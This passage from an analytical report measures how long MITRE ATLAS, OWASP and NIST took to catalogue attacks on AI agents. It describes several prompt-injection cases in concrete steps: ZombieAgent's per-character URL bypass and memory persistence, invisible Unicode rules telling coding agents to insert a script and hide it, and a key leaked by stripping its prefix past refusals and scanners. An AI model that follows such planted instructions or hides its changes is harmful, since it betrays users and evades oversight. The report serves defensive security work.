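The lags for the case studies vary widely, and MITRE did not add the attacks in the order in which they became public.

| Attack | Date in ATLAS | First public account | Case study created | Lag from publication (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 23 November 2023 | 19 October to 4 November 2023 | 22 April 2025 | 535 to 551 |
| Zenity's attack on Copilot | 8 August 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 14 March 2025 | 218 |
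| Slack AI | 20 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 (ATLAS's date) | 7 November 2025 | 444 |
| EchoLeak | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 384 |
| ZombieAgent | 25 September 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 204 |

ATLAS's date for EchoLeak, May 2025, is when Microsoft deployed the fix, before the public knew of the attack.

A second Zenity demonstration makes MITRE's delay in adding EchoLeak look odd. Zenity built a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, and had it monitor an inbox. Emails to that inbox made the agent retrieve private customer data and send it out through its own email tool, with no employee involved. MITRE dates the demonstration to June 2025, the month EchoLeak was published. It added the demonstration on 7 November 2025, so it was clearly recording thefts of this kind by then, but it did not add EchoLeak until 235 days later.

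### ZombieAgent

*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a similar attack on ChatGPT through Connectors, a feature that links ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Teams and Google Drive. Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to a connected Gmail inbox. When the user asked for ordinary help with the inbox, ChatGPT read the email, collected information from the connected services and sent that information out by opening web addresses.

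OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from building or altering web addresses, since an attacker could use them to carry stolen data. Radware bypassed the restriction by supplying a ready-made list with a different address for each character. ChatGPT then spelled out the data by opening the addresses one at a time. Radware also made ChatGPT store instructions in its memory so that the theft would continue in later conversations, and showed that a hijacked assistant could email the same instructions to the user's contacts.

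The case study took 309 days to appear, counting from ATLAS's date of 25 September 2025, but that date is close to when Radware privately reported the attack to OpenAI. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* places that report in September and the patch in mid-December, and SecurityBrief US covered the public disclosure on 8 January 2026. The lag from public disclosure is 204 days. Radware and OpenAI kept the attack private for the other 105 days.

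LLM Response Rendering depends on the user's application displaying a response, so it doesn't quite cover ZombieAgent, which ran on OpenAI's servers, as SecurityBrief US explains, and may leave no trace in a company's own logs. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, from MITRE's autumn 2025 update, is a closer match. It was in ATLAS before ZombieAgent became public, so MITRE again had a suitable technique months before it had the case.

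ZombieAgent's predecessor, ShadowLeak, may never have entered ATLAS, whose July 2026 file appears to have no separate case study of it. Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, a week after EchoLeak's publication, and OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had been fixed.

### How OWASP and NIST covered the class

The Prompt Injection risk on OWASP's 2025 list covered EchoLeak broadly, as it did tool poisoning. Ravia considers it the best classification, though the chain also involved two other risks on the list. Reddy and Gujral wrote in September 2025 but used OWASP's 2023 list. They split the attack across five of its ten risks, from prompt injection for the email to overreliance for the missing source. A team that looked up just one of the five would have found only part of the attack.

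OWASP named EchoLeak 203 days before MITRE's ATLAS case study did. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, gives EchoLeak as the example for Agent Goal Hijack, the first risk on the agent list. The announcement appeared on 9 December 2025, 181 days after EchoLeak was published. Agent Goal Hijack covers any attack that makes an agent serve the attacker's goals, so it counts as broad coverage with a named example.

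NIST's AI 100-2 report also gave this case broad coverage. Reddy and Gujral say NIST called indirect prompt injection "generative AI's greatest security flaw", but they give no reference for the phrase. The nearest NIST publication they cite is from 2024, so the quotation is poor evidence of what the 2025 edition says.

They also match each step of EchoLeak to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. For example, they place the retrieval of an outsider's email under least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. Because the catalogue isn't specific to AI, a defender would have had to work out that an email in an assistant's context was a question of access rights.

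### Whether the late case study counts as a lag

The lag for LLM Response Rendering can be positive or negative, depending on which attack starts the clock.

| Taxonomy and entry | Date | Days after the Bard post | Days after EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP: Prompt Injection, 2025 list | before 1 April 2025 | – | negative (broad coverage) |
| NIST: indirect prompt injection in AI 100-2 | before 1 April 2025 | – | negative (broad coverage) |
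| ATLAS: LLM Response Rendering | 15 April 2025 | 528 to 544 | −57 |
| ATLAS: Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | 29 October 2025 | 725 to 741 | 140 |
| OWASP: Agent Goal Hijack, citing EchoLeak | 9 December 2025 | 766 to 782 | 181 (broad coverage) |
| ATLAS: EchoLeak case study | 30 June 2026 | – | 384 (case study only) |

The delay for this technique is better measured from the Bard post, because the more famous attack came later and used the same mechanism. The figure of −57 days is calculated correctly, but it doesn't measure how quickly MITRE reacts to new research.

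ATLAS took 384 days to document EchoLeak, though this delay was less serious than the 528-day one. ATLAS had no record of EchoLeak by name until 30 June 2026, but it already included the technique. The Bard case study also already contained the most useful warning for developers, that a list of approved domains fails if one of those domains will pass data on. A developer who read that case study in April 2025 could have checked an assistant for the same weakness two months before EchoLeak became public.

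The delay matters more if Ravia is right that more specific categories help engineers build defences. Ravia compares prompt injection to "buffer overflow", a broad family of software flaws in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Naming the sub-family of stack overflows helped engineers develop stack canaries, a defence against that specific flaw. Aim Labs proposed "LLM scope violation" as a similarly specific name for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. A defence against it could check whether an outsider's email was influencing the use of internal files, even if the email's wording seemed innocent.

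MITRE's case study doesn't use the term "scope violation" and classifies the behaviour under several techniques. If scope violation is a separate class, EchoLeak is its first public account, and ATLAS apparently still had no named entry for it after 384 days.

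## Poisoned instruction files for coding agents

The earliest known public account of a poisoned instruction file is the Rules File Backdoor, which Pillar Security published on 18 March 2025. After 196 days, MITRE created an ATLAS technique that fits part of the attack, and after 234 days it created a case study. OWASP and NIST cover the attack only through broader categories. Pillar had tested the attack on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and both vendors replied that users were responsible for the risk.

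### How instruction files steer an agent

A coding agent starts each session without information about a project's conventions, so developers write them in an instruction file. Cursor reads rules from the .cursor/rules folder, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and several agents read AGENTS.md. Each agent adds the file's text to the model's context as standing instructions from the developer. Pillar's report on the attack, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025), lists coding standards, project architecture and best practices as typical contents.

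Developers often copy instruction files from public collections such as cursor.directory, and a team usually keeps one shared copy in the project's repository. Karliner found that teams rarely check the files because they look like harmless configuration.

A poisoned file therefore lasts and spreads as easily as a useful one. Everyone who downloads the project gets it, and it affects every later session in which an agent writes code. Anyone who makes a separate copy of the repository (a fork) usually copies the file too. An attacker can also put the file in a starter template, post it on a developer forum or offer it to a popular project as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging.

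Malicious commands are harder to filter out of instruction files than out of email. Ordinary emails seldom contain commands to a language model, so a filter can treat any such command as suspicious. In a rules file, every line is a command to the model. A filter would have to work out which commands are harmful, but a rule to add a certain script to every web page could be an attack or company policy.

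### The Rules File Backdoor

Pillar hid its instructions in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some with no visible shape. Zero-width joiners control how neighbouring characters connect, bidirectional markers control whether text runs left or right, and a block called Tags has an invisible counterpart for each English letter. A person who opens the file sees nothing unusual, but a model receives the characters as data and can often decode them. In a harmless example, invisible characters in the reference list of Karliner's article spell out a request for 20 evil emoji and a joke about getting hacked.

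The blog Embrace The Red had already described the hiding method in 2024. Pillar's contribution was to use it in a file whose instructions coding agents follow.

The visible text of Pillar's rules file was a harmless line about following HTML5 best practices. The hidden text, which MITRE reproduces in its case study, instructed the model to add a script from an outside website to the bottom of the HTML file and not to mention the change. Its pretext was that company policy required the script for security. When Pillar asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page, the agent added the script and did not mention it in its reply. The same attack worked in GitHub Copilot.

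The script would run in the browser of anyone who visited the finished page, so the victims could include people who had never used a coding agent. Karliner describes other rules an attacker could hide, such as a preference for weak encryption or a debugging practice that leaks passwords.

Karliner's claim that the attack remains undetected during both code generation and review is too strong for the HTML example. Someone reviewing the rules file would not see the hidden characters, and Pillar found that GitHub's pull request pages did not show them either. But the script is visible in the generated page's code, and a developer who read it closely could find it. Developers are less likely to do so because the agent doesn't mention the script, and because of what Karliner calls automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it.

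### The vendors' replies

Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. On 6 March Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration the next day, and on 8 March Cursor repeated that the issue was not a vulnerability on its side. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

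There is a reasonable case for this position. The developer chose to add the file, and the agent followed it as it would any other rules file. Developers also take responsibility for the outside code they add to a project. The argument is much weaker for invisible text because a developer cannot review instructions that the editor and the website do not display.

On 1 May 2025, 44 days after Pillar published its report, GitHub (2025) announced that github.com would show a warning on any file that contains hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to the report. It advised users to open such a file in an editor that shows the hidden characters and check that they are necessary. The warning came 152 days before the ATLAS technique. It doesn't help developers who download a project without viewing the file on the website, and it cannot detect a malicious rule written in visible text.

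### How well the ATLAS technique fits

The ATLAS technique is Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081), which MITRE created on 30 September 2025. It was one of 15 new techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE lists for version 5.0.0, which included agent techniques from its work with Zenity. Pillar's research may therefore not have influenced this technique.

MITRE's description of the technique fits a poisoned rules file well. According to MITRE, malicious changes to a configuration outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. The examples include hidden instructions to steal data.

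The technique's description fits less well with how the attack reaches the victim. It covers attackers who modify configuration files on a system, but Pillar's attacker needs no access to the victim's system and instead publishes a poisoned file that the victim downloads. In the case study, MITRE applies the technique to the point when users pull the latest rules file, replacing their own configuration.

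An attack on the personal assistant OpenClaw fits the wording better. PromptRiskDB, an independent index of ATLAS, lists it under the same technique. A researcher stole a login token when the user clicked a malicious link, then used the token to change the agent's settings, turning off user confirmation and letting the agent run commands outside its isolated environment.

The two attacks need different defences. An alert for unexpected configuration changes could catch the OpenClaw attack. In Pillar's attack, the change arrives in a routine project update that the developer asked for, so someone has to inspect the file's contents before accepting the update. A defender who read only the technique's description might set up the alert and never inspect the files.

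MITRE's case study AML.CS0041, created on 7 November 2025, covers the route properly. It divides the attack into nine steps, each with its own technique.

| Step in the attack | ATLAS technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Put a malicious script on a public website | AML.T0079 | Resource Development |
| Write the prompt | AML.T0065 | Resource Development |
| Hide it in a rules file with invisible characters | AML.T0068 | Defense Evasion |
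| Share the file in open-source communities | AML.T0010.001 | Initial Access |
| Users pull the poisoned file | AML.T0081 | Persistence |
| The agent reads the file and follows the prompt | AML.T0051.000 | Execution |
| A false company policy overcomes the model's safeguards | AML.T0054 | Defense Evasion |
| The agent doesn't mention the change | AML.T0067 | Defense Evasion |
| Developers and their users receive unsafe code | AML.T0048.003 | Impact |

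ATLAS lists Pillar's attack under AML.T0051.000, its number for direct prompt injection, although the attack is indirect. MITRE may have chosen the direct label because a rules file takes the place of the developer's own instructions. A search of ATLAS for indirect injections would miss this case, as it would EchoLeak.

The case study was also the first ATLAS entry that a defender could easily have found by searching for "rules file", since its title contains the phrase and the technique's entry doesn't. The lag is 196 days if a technique counts once MITRE applies it to the attack, but a defender who looked up the attack by name would have had to wait 234 days.

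As of July 2026, MITRE had no sub-technique for instruction files under either AML.T0081 or AI Agent Context Poisoning. It created both techniques on the same day and gave Context Poisoning separate sub-techniques for instructions planted in an agent's memory and in a chat thread. Text planted in an instruction file also lasts between sessions, so MITRE could have given these files their own sub-technique.

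### Skill packages

ATLAS named one kind of instruction file, the kind used by skills, on 31 July 2026, 500 days after Pillar's report. The tool-poisoning sub-technique Definition and Instructions covers these files, such as the one in the poisoned ClawdBot skill from January. A project's CLAUDE.md or rules file doesn't give the agent a new ability or describe a tool, so the sub-technique doesn't clearly cover it. If an attacker put the same hidden paragraph in a skill and in a project's rules file, an analyst using ATLAS would label the first as tool poisoning and the second as a configuration change. Two teams counting attacks by technique could easily miss that they had seen the same method.

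### OWASP and NIST

None of the ten risks on OWASP's list for agents is specific to instruction files. The closest is ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which OWASP published with the rest of the list on 9 December 2025, 266 days after Pillar's report. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give an exploit of GitHub's MCP server as the example for ASI04. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04*, a security vendor's glossary page, describes the entry as extending the Supply Chain risk on the 2025 list for language-model applications. The page lists patterns that include tool descriptors with hidden payloads and poisoned prompt templates loaded from outside. A shared rules file works much like such a template.

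In its coverage of the OWASP list, the security news outlet SC Media used the Rules File Backdoor to illustrate supply chain risk for agents, noting that developers share rules in communities and project templates. A reader could therefore have placed the attack under ASI04, though that entry covers it only broadly.

NIST's closest category is again indirect prompt injection in AI 100-2.

### Dates and lags

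All lags run from 18 March 2025. ATLAS dates are creation dates.

| Taxonomy and entry | Date | Broad coverage (days) | Named entry (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS: AI Supply Chain Compromise | 13 May 2021 | −1,405 | – |
| OWASP: Prompt Injection and Supply Chain, 2025 list | before 18 March 2025 | negative | – |
| NIST: indirect prompt injection in AI 100-2 | before 18 March 2025 | negative | – |
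| ATLAS: Modify AI Agent Configuration | 30 September 2025 | – | 196 (partial fit) |
| ATLAS: Rules File Backdoor case study | 7 November 2025 | – | 234 (case study only) |
| OWASP: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 9 December 2025 | 266 | – |
| ATLAS: Definition and Instructions | 31 July 2026 | – | 500 (skills only) |

### Real attacks in 2026

The earliest known real-world attempt to use a poisoned instruction file came almost a year after Pillar's report. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories, according to Datadog, one of the companies it targeted. The account's owner claimed that it was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model.

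In one repository, ambient-code/platform, the attacker replaced CLAUDE.md with instructions for Claude Code. VPN Central's *Hackerbot-Claw Bot Attacks* reports that the instructions were meant to make Claude Code commit malicious changes, and that Claude recognised the file as a supply chain attack. InfoQ (2026) calls this the first documented attack by one AI on another, though that description depends on the attacker's own claim to be an AI.

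The campaign did its worst damage by other means. At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, the attacker stole an access token and deleted 178 releases. StepSecurity, which investigated the campaign, describes a weakness behind another of the thefts. Some projects automatically run code from an outsider's pull request before anyone has approved it, and give that code access to the project's credentials. A similar setup would explain how Claude Code read an outsider's CLAUDE.md, although StepSecurity's example involved a poisoned script. If so, requiring people to review instruction files before merging would not have stopped the attack, because it didn't depend on a maintainer merging the file.

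TrapDoor, a larger campaign, followed in May 2026. Blockport's *Malicious packages and AI prompts threaten DeFi deployments* reports that the security company Socket disclosed it on 24 May. The attackers published 34 malicious packages on three public registries to steal developers' credentials. They also used pull requests to try to add .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md files to well-known AI projects, including LangChain and Browser Use. The files contained instructions hidden in zero-width characters, as in Pillar's demonstration. According to Notebookcheck, these instructions presented the theft to the coding agent as a routine security scan.

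The pull requests had dull titles about documentation and development standards. Cybercrime Club, a small security site, writes that GitHub flagged the files for hidden bidirectional characters. The flag may have come from the warning GitHub has shown for bidirectional text since 2021, rather than the one that followed Pillar's report. It is unclear whether any agent followed the planted instructions.

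ATLAS added a technique for this class, AML.T0081, 150 days before the first known misuse, the hackerbot-claw campaign, began. The lag from first misuse is therefore −150 days. But the July 2026 data had no case study of hackerbot-claw, 151 days after its last recorded activity, or of TrapDoor, 68 days after Socket disclosed it.

MITRE also still graded AML.T0081 as "demonstrated", not "realized". The attempt on CLAUDE.md failed, but that doesn't fully explain the grade. MITRE grades Deploy AI Agent as "realized", apparently because of the Amazon Q attack, which also failed. By that standard, the two campaigns of 2026 should be enough to raise AML.T0081's grade.

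### The missing CVE

A vulnerability usually gets a CVE only if the vendor accepts that its product is at fault. Cursor and GitHub did not accept that their products were at fault, and PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor* lists no CVEs for the attack. The attack was therefore absent from the vulnerability feeds that many security teams and researchers follow.

The Amazon Q incident received a CVE because the planted prompt went out in Amazon's own extension, so there was a specific faulty version to identify. A poisoned rules file that a developer adds to a project is not part of Cursor, so there is no faulty version of Cursor to withdraw.

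Attacks through project files are harder to classify when the files contain settings as well as instructions. Check Point Research demonstrated remote code execution and theft of API tokens through Claude Code's project files. If a program runs a command from a project's settings without permission, the vendor can make it ask first. There is no equally simple fix when a model follows a harmful instruction in a file it is meant to follow.

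A missing CVE can hurt security teams more than taxonomy maintainers. Many teams use CVSS, the standard severity score for CVEs, to decide what to fix first. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* points out that a team relying only on those scores would miss TrapDoor, which has no CVE. Phoenix sells an alternative, but the point is sound. TrapDoor went without a CVE even though no vendor refused responsibility, because malicious packages are not flaws in a vendor's product.

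Maintainers could have learned of Pillar's attack from other sources. OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* (2025), an entry in a public AI incident monitor based on news reports, is dated 18 March. It describes the attack as a vulnerability, a label Cursor had rejected ten days earlier. GitHub's notice in May also referred to Pillar's research.

The dates give little sign that the lack of a CVE for the Rules File Backdoor slowed MITRE down. Its case study took 234 days. EchoLeak had a CVE on the day of publication, but its case study still took 384 days. The Amazon Q incident also had a CVE, and its case study appeared 191 days after Amazon acknowledged the incident. Three cases are too few to rule out an effect.

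## How MITRE ATLAS adds techniques and cases

MITRE took a median of 227 days to create an ATLAS case study of an attack on an AI agent. That figure covers 20 attacks in the July 2026 data, with lags from 3 to 516 days. The four shortest lags are for attacks on the personal assistant OpenClaw, and MITRE created all four case studies on the same day in February 2026. Without them, the median is 310 days.

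### From proposal to entry

Anyone can propose an addition. Researchers can submit a case study through the ATLAS website or comment on existing techniques and mitigations. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, the website checks uploaded case studies against a schema, a formal description of the fields a file must contain. The check can catch a badly formed file, but people have to judge whether the attack worked and whether ATLAS already covers it.

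Victims of real attacks can report them more privately through an AI incident website that MITRE launched in September 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the site as a way for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised data. MITRE accepts reports from anyone. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who respectively head ATLAS and direct the research centre that helped build the site, say the reports go into a protected database under a data-sharing agreement. Trusted contributors could therefore learn of an attack long before ATLAS has a public entry for it, and some reports may never lead to one. A lag calculated from ATLAS data reflects only the public entries.

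A new case study can show that ATLAS lacks a technique. Colter and colleagues list four techniques that came from work on case studies in 2024. One of the cases involved software packages that ChatGPT had made up. An attacker can publish malware under an invented package name and wait for users to install it on the model's advice. ATLAS added Discover LLM Hallucinations for finding such names and Publish Hallucinated Entities for exploiting them.

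MITRE does not appear to have published how long a review takes or how many proposals it turns down.

### What counts as evidence

ATLAS includes researchers' exercises as well as real attacks, but ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, is stricter. Its *Contribute* page excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything seen only in exercises. Contributors must show that real attackers used the behaviour and explain how it differs from existing entries.

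The difference matters for agents because 19 of the 20 attacks behind the 227-day median were exercises. In the other, the Amazon Q incident, a real intruder planted the malicious prompt. Under ATT&CK's rule, ATLAS could not have added the 19 attacks based on the exercises alone.

Because of the looser rule, readers can't assume an ATLAS technique is in use. MITRE's maturity grades ("feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized") are meant to help with this, and a newer filter on the ATLAS website lets users sort the matrix by grade.

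A grade of "feasible" may mean only that ATLAS has no suitable case study. For example, MITRE grades searching preprints for information about a target as "demonstrated" but searching technical blogs as only "feasible", although attackers can obviously read blogs. The grades probably differ because one of the oldest ATLAS case studies describes researchers who chose their target from a preprint, while MITRE has no such case for blogs.

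If so, the grades also lag, because a technique stays at "demonstrated" until MITRE documents a real attack that used it, however common such attacks have become. A security team that filtered out everything below "realized" would miss poisoned instruction files, although attackers had tried to plant them in at least two campaigns by July 2026.

### The techniques from Zenity

Most of the agent techniques in the September 2025 release came from the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source list that Zenity maintains, compiled from its own research and other published work. Zenity and MITRE adapted 14 entries from it for ATLAS, seven techniques and seven sub-techniques. MITRE's release notes list 15 additions because they include LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, which isn't on Zenity's list.

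The 14 entries cover most stages of an attack on a company's agent. An attacker can start with Discover AI Agent Configuration, which has sub-techniques for finding out what data the agent can search, which tools it has and what triggers it, such as an incoming email. Two techniques cover stealing passwords and keys, one by reading them from the agent's settings and the other by asking the agent to find them in internal documents loaded into its search database.

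The attacker can then use the agent to collect other data, either from that database or through the agent's tools, and send it out with Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. To keep control, the attacker can change the agent's configuration or poison its context, either in one chat thread or in memory that carries over to later conversations.

These techniques arrived as a batch when MITRE and Zenity merged their work, so their dates don't measure how quickly anyone reacted to a particular attack. ATLAS dates a demonstration of memory poisoning against ChatGPT to February 2024. The Embrace The Red researcher hid a prompt in a shared Google Doc, which caused ChatGPT to store false facts that persisted in later chats. ATLAS added the matching sub-technique about 19 months later and the case study in November 2025.

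Zenity contributed another five techniques to the first update of 2026. One of them, AI Service API, is based on a single real incident, the SesameOp malware. For another, AI Agent Clickbait, Zenity gives a hypothetical example in which a purchasing agent follows hidden instructions on a supplier's web page. Embrace The Red had already published a working demonstration on 24 May 2025, using a website that asked visitors whether they were a computer and told them to follow instructions to confirm it. Anthropic's computer-use agent clicked a button that copied a command, and the agent then opened a terminal, pasted the command and ran it. The command opened the calculator, but it could have installed malware. MITRE created the technique 185 days after the demonstration and the case study another 126 days later.

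Zenity has a commercial interest in what ATLAS includes. It tells security managers that buyers increasingly judge products like its own by how well they match frameworks such as ATLAS. The emphasis of the agent entries therefore partly reflects one vendor's view of the problem. The techniques can still be right, and several describe attacks that other companies demonstrated.

### The companies that fund the work

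Much of the recent work on ATLAS comes from Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The Center runs joint research with its members, none of which are government bodies. Its *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (2024) is partly an appeal for more companies to contribute expertise and money. On its *Secure AI* page, the Center describes the participants as funding the research and asks others to supply incident data.

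Fifteen organisations took part in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 for the phase that ended in April 2026, and ten of those were also on the 2024 list. The newcomers were Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens and Sopra Steria. Five of the 16 are banks. Microsoft is the only participant on either list whose products were targets in the 20 agent cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Zenity are on neither list, so a company can shape ATLAS without joining the project.

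Participants bring material from their own work. In 2024 Booz Allen Hamilton gathered research on membership inference, a way to find out whether a model's training data included a particular record. Standard Chartered warned that attackers could strip the safety training from models whose parameters are public. Intel argued for logging each use of a model, which became one of the project's recommended mitigations. By May 2026 Secure AI had helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

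### From irregular updates to monthly releases

MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. An archived list from MITRE has 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, an average of about one every three months. The longest gap was seven months, from March to October 2024. Many of the updates were small, and in 2024 Liaghati and Baker still described the main update as "bi-annual". MITRE had also promised to update ATLAS whenever a new version of ATT&CK came out, which happens roughly every six months.

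A half-yearly schedule can delay a finished entry by at most six months. Thirteen of the 20 agent case studies took longer than that, so the schedule alone can't explain their lags.

Cunningham and Dotter announced the move to monthly releases on 6 May 2026, along with a new process for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies. Not every month has produced new case studies. The July 2026 file has no case studies created in April or May, although MITRE edited existing entries on 30 April and 27 May. It has six created at the end of June and five created at the end of July.

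The July release is the latest one known. A monthly schedule would have produced four more by the end of November, but there was no sign of them as of 5 December 2026. MITRE may have slowed its releases, or later ones may have attracted little notice. The lags given here for missing entries therefore run only to 31 July.

### The OpenClaw response

OpenClaw, originally called ClawdBot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and use through ordinary chat apps. It can read files, run commands and send messages, and users can extend it with skills written by other people. In ten days, researchers published four ways to attack it.

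ATLAS dates the first attack to 25 January 2026. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find hundreds of public OpenClaw control pages. Some had no login, and O'Reilly showed that a badly configured proxy could let an attacker past the login. The settings behind these pages contained keys for Anthropic's models and credentials for Telegram, Slack and Signal. O'Reilly could also ask the assistant to run commands, and in at least one case this gave full control of the container, the isolated environment where the assistant ran.

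The next day O'Reilly published the poisoned skill that 16 users ran within eight hours. The MITRE (2026) report on OpenClaw gives a figure of more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. The two figures probably measure different things. The 16 were users whose assistants contacted O'Reilly's server. O'Reilly may have inflated the download counter to make the skill look popular, since MITRE links the larger figure to API weaknesses that created a false sense of trust.

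On 1 February, researchers at DepthFirst demonstrated the attack that used a stolen login token to turn off user confirmation. The attack took milliseconds. Unlike the two earlier attacks, it exploited a specific flaw in OpenClaw's code, CVE-2026-25253.

HiddenLayer's attack, dated 3 February, started with a web page containing hidden instructions that imitated the special markers OpenClaw uses to structure its conversations with the model. The model treated the instructions as part of its own control system and ran a script without asking the user. The script added the attacker's instructions to the system prompt, the text the model receives at the start of each session. From then on, the assistant would take new commands from the attacker's server.

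All four attacks were exercises, and MITRE created case studies for them on Friday 6 February. The lags between attack and case study were 12, 11, 5 and 3 days. The report followed the next Monday. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) credits the work to the leader of the Secure AI project and the Center's research team.

For the report, the team broke each attack into ATLAS techniques and combined the results into one graph. They wanted to find techniques that several attacks depend on, since blocking one of those could stop more than one attack. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent call its tools, and changing its configuration. This is useful for someone who has to secure OpenClaw with limited time, though four attacks are a small sample for deciding which techniques are common.

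The speed left gaps in MITRE's advice to defenders. For three of the techniques in its report's table, MITRE gives no mitigation and says the matter is "still under investigation". One of the three, Modify AI Agent Configuration, was by then 132 days old, and MITRE had already applied it to the Rules File Backdoor.

The report is also unclear about which techniques were new. It says seven are new and unique to OpenClaw but doesn't mark them in the table, where several of the entries are older. It also says researchers or attackers had already used all the techniques elsewhere, which seems inconsistent with "unique". It calls one technique Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, while the July file has Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, created in October 2025. These are probably the same technique, so a search for the name used in the report could miss the current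 entry.

MITRE described the report as the first in a series on agents. Three months later, Cunningham and Dotter presented it as the start of a faster process for major AI events, but did not name a second report. MITRE added the next batch of agent case studies on 31 March 2026, with lags of 311 to 397 days.

### Lags for 20 agent attacks

The 20 attacks meet three conditions:

- MITRE created the case study between March 2025 and July 2026.
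- The target was an assistant or agent that searches a user's data or acts through tools, or software for building one.
- ATLAS gives the date of the attack to the day.

Each lag below runs from ATLAS's date for the attack to the creation date of the case study.

| Case studies created | Attacks and lags (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | Zenity's attack on Copilot (218), Morris II (374) | 296 |
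| 22 April 2025 | Google Bard (516) | 516 |
| 7 November 2025 | Atlassian's MCP server (141), Rules File Backdoor (234), Slack AI (444) | 234 |
| 30 January 2026 | Amazon Q (201), Cursor through a web-scraping tool (220), Claude computer use (463) | 220 |
| 6 February 2026 | Four attacks on OpenClaw (3, 5, 11, 12) | 8 |
| 31 March 2026 | AI ClickFix (311), Invariant Labs' poisoned tool (364), LLMSmith (397) | 364 |
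| 30 June 2026 | Semantic Kernel (54) | 54 |
| 31 July 2026 | Claude Code GitHub Action (56), ZombieAgent (309), Gemini calendar invitations (359) | 309 |

Some choices about which cases to include are debatable. Morris II is a prompt that copies itself from one email assistant to the next, and its authors tested it on their own system. LLMSmith is a study of 20 flaws in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. Excluding both lowers the median from 227 days to 219. The rule narrowly excludes an attack that could make a Lenovo chatbot produce malicious web code (315 days) and malware that relays commands through AI services (133 days). Adding these two to the original set leaves the median unchanged.

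ATLAS dates five more agent attacks only by month, including EchoLeak and the postmark-mcp theft. The memory attack on ChatGPT and an attack on Gemini that delayed its tool calls until the user's next message both took at least 617 days to appear in ATLAS, longer than any case in the table. With all five attacks included, the median delay is 234 days.

The dates themselves cause larger errors in individual cases. ATLAS dates LLMSmith to February 2025, but the researchers posted their paper in September 2023. The lag from that posting is 913 to 942 days, more than twice the figure in the table. ZombieAgent's lag shrinks to 204 days when counted from public disclosure.

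The end date of a lag can also be wrong. Liaghati and Baker list Morris II among the case studies for a project release on 2 October 2024, but the July 2026 file gives its creation date as 14 March 2025. The other three case studies on their list have the same creation date. If the Morris II case study was published in the October release, its lag was 211 days, not 374. Using creation dates may therefore overstate some of the older lags by more than five months.

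Correcting these three and using the public dates for Bard and Amazon Q lowers the median from 227 to about 215 days. The typical lag is still seven to eight months, although several of the individual figures are unreliable.

### New attacks and old ones

The June and July releases cover both recent findings and older ones. The two quickest entries came from research by Microsoft's Defender team. In Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, one search tool treated part of the model's input as program code, so an injected prompt could run commands on the host machine. Microsoft published this finding on 7 May 2026, and ATLAS added the case study 54 days later.

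The other attack targeted a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub projects. A prompt hidden in a comment or issue and disguised as a compliance review made the agent read a secret key from its environment. The agent then printed the key without its usual opening characters, and this omission bypassed both Claude's refusals and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. Anthropic had fixed the flaw a month before Microsoft described it on 5 June, and MITRE added the case 56 days after publication.

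On the same day, 31 July, MITRE added the calendar-invitation attack on Gemini from the previous August, a delay of 359 days. Researchers at SafeBreach could use the attack to make Gemini delete appointments, stream the user's video to a Zoom meeting or open the windows of a connected home.

Including old attacks makes ATLAS more complete, but each one adds a long lag to the figures, which makes ATLAS look slower and hides any improvement. Excluding OpenClaw, the median lag is 304 days for case studies created in 2025 and 310 days for those created in 2026, which suggests that nothing changed.

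Sorted by attack date, the table shows much shorter lags for recent attacks. All six attacks from 2026 had a case study within 56 days, while the quickest case study for the 14 earlier attacks took 141 days. MITRE seems to have become faster with some new attacks, but the comparison favours recent ones because a 2026 attack with a lag of 300 days could not be in a file from July. The hackerbot-claw campaign, for example, was still missing. A fair comparison has to wait until at least 2027, when attacks from early 2026 that MITRE missed at first will have had as long to appear as the older ones had.

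### What ATT&CK added in October 2026

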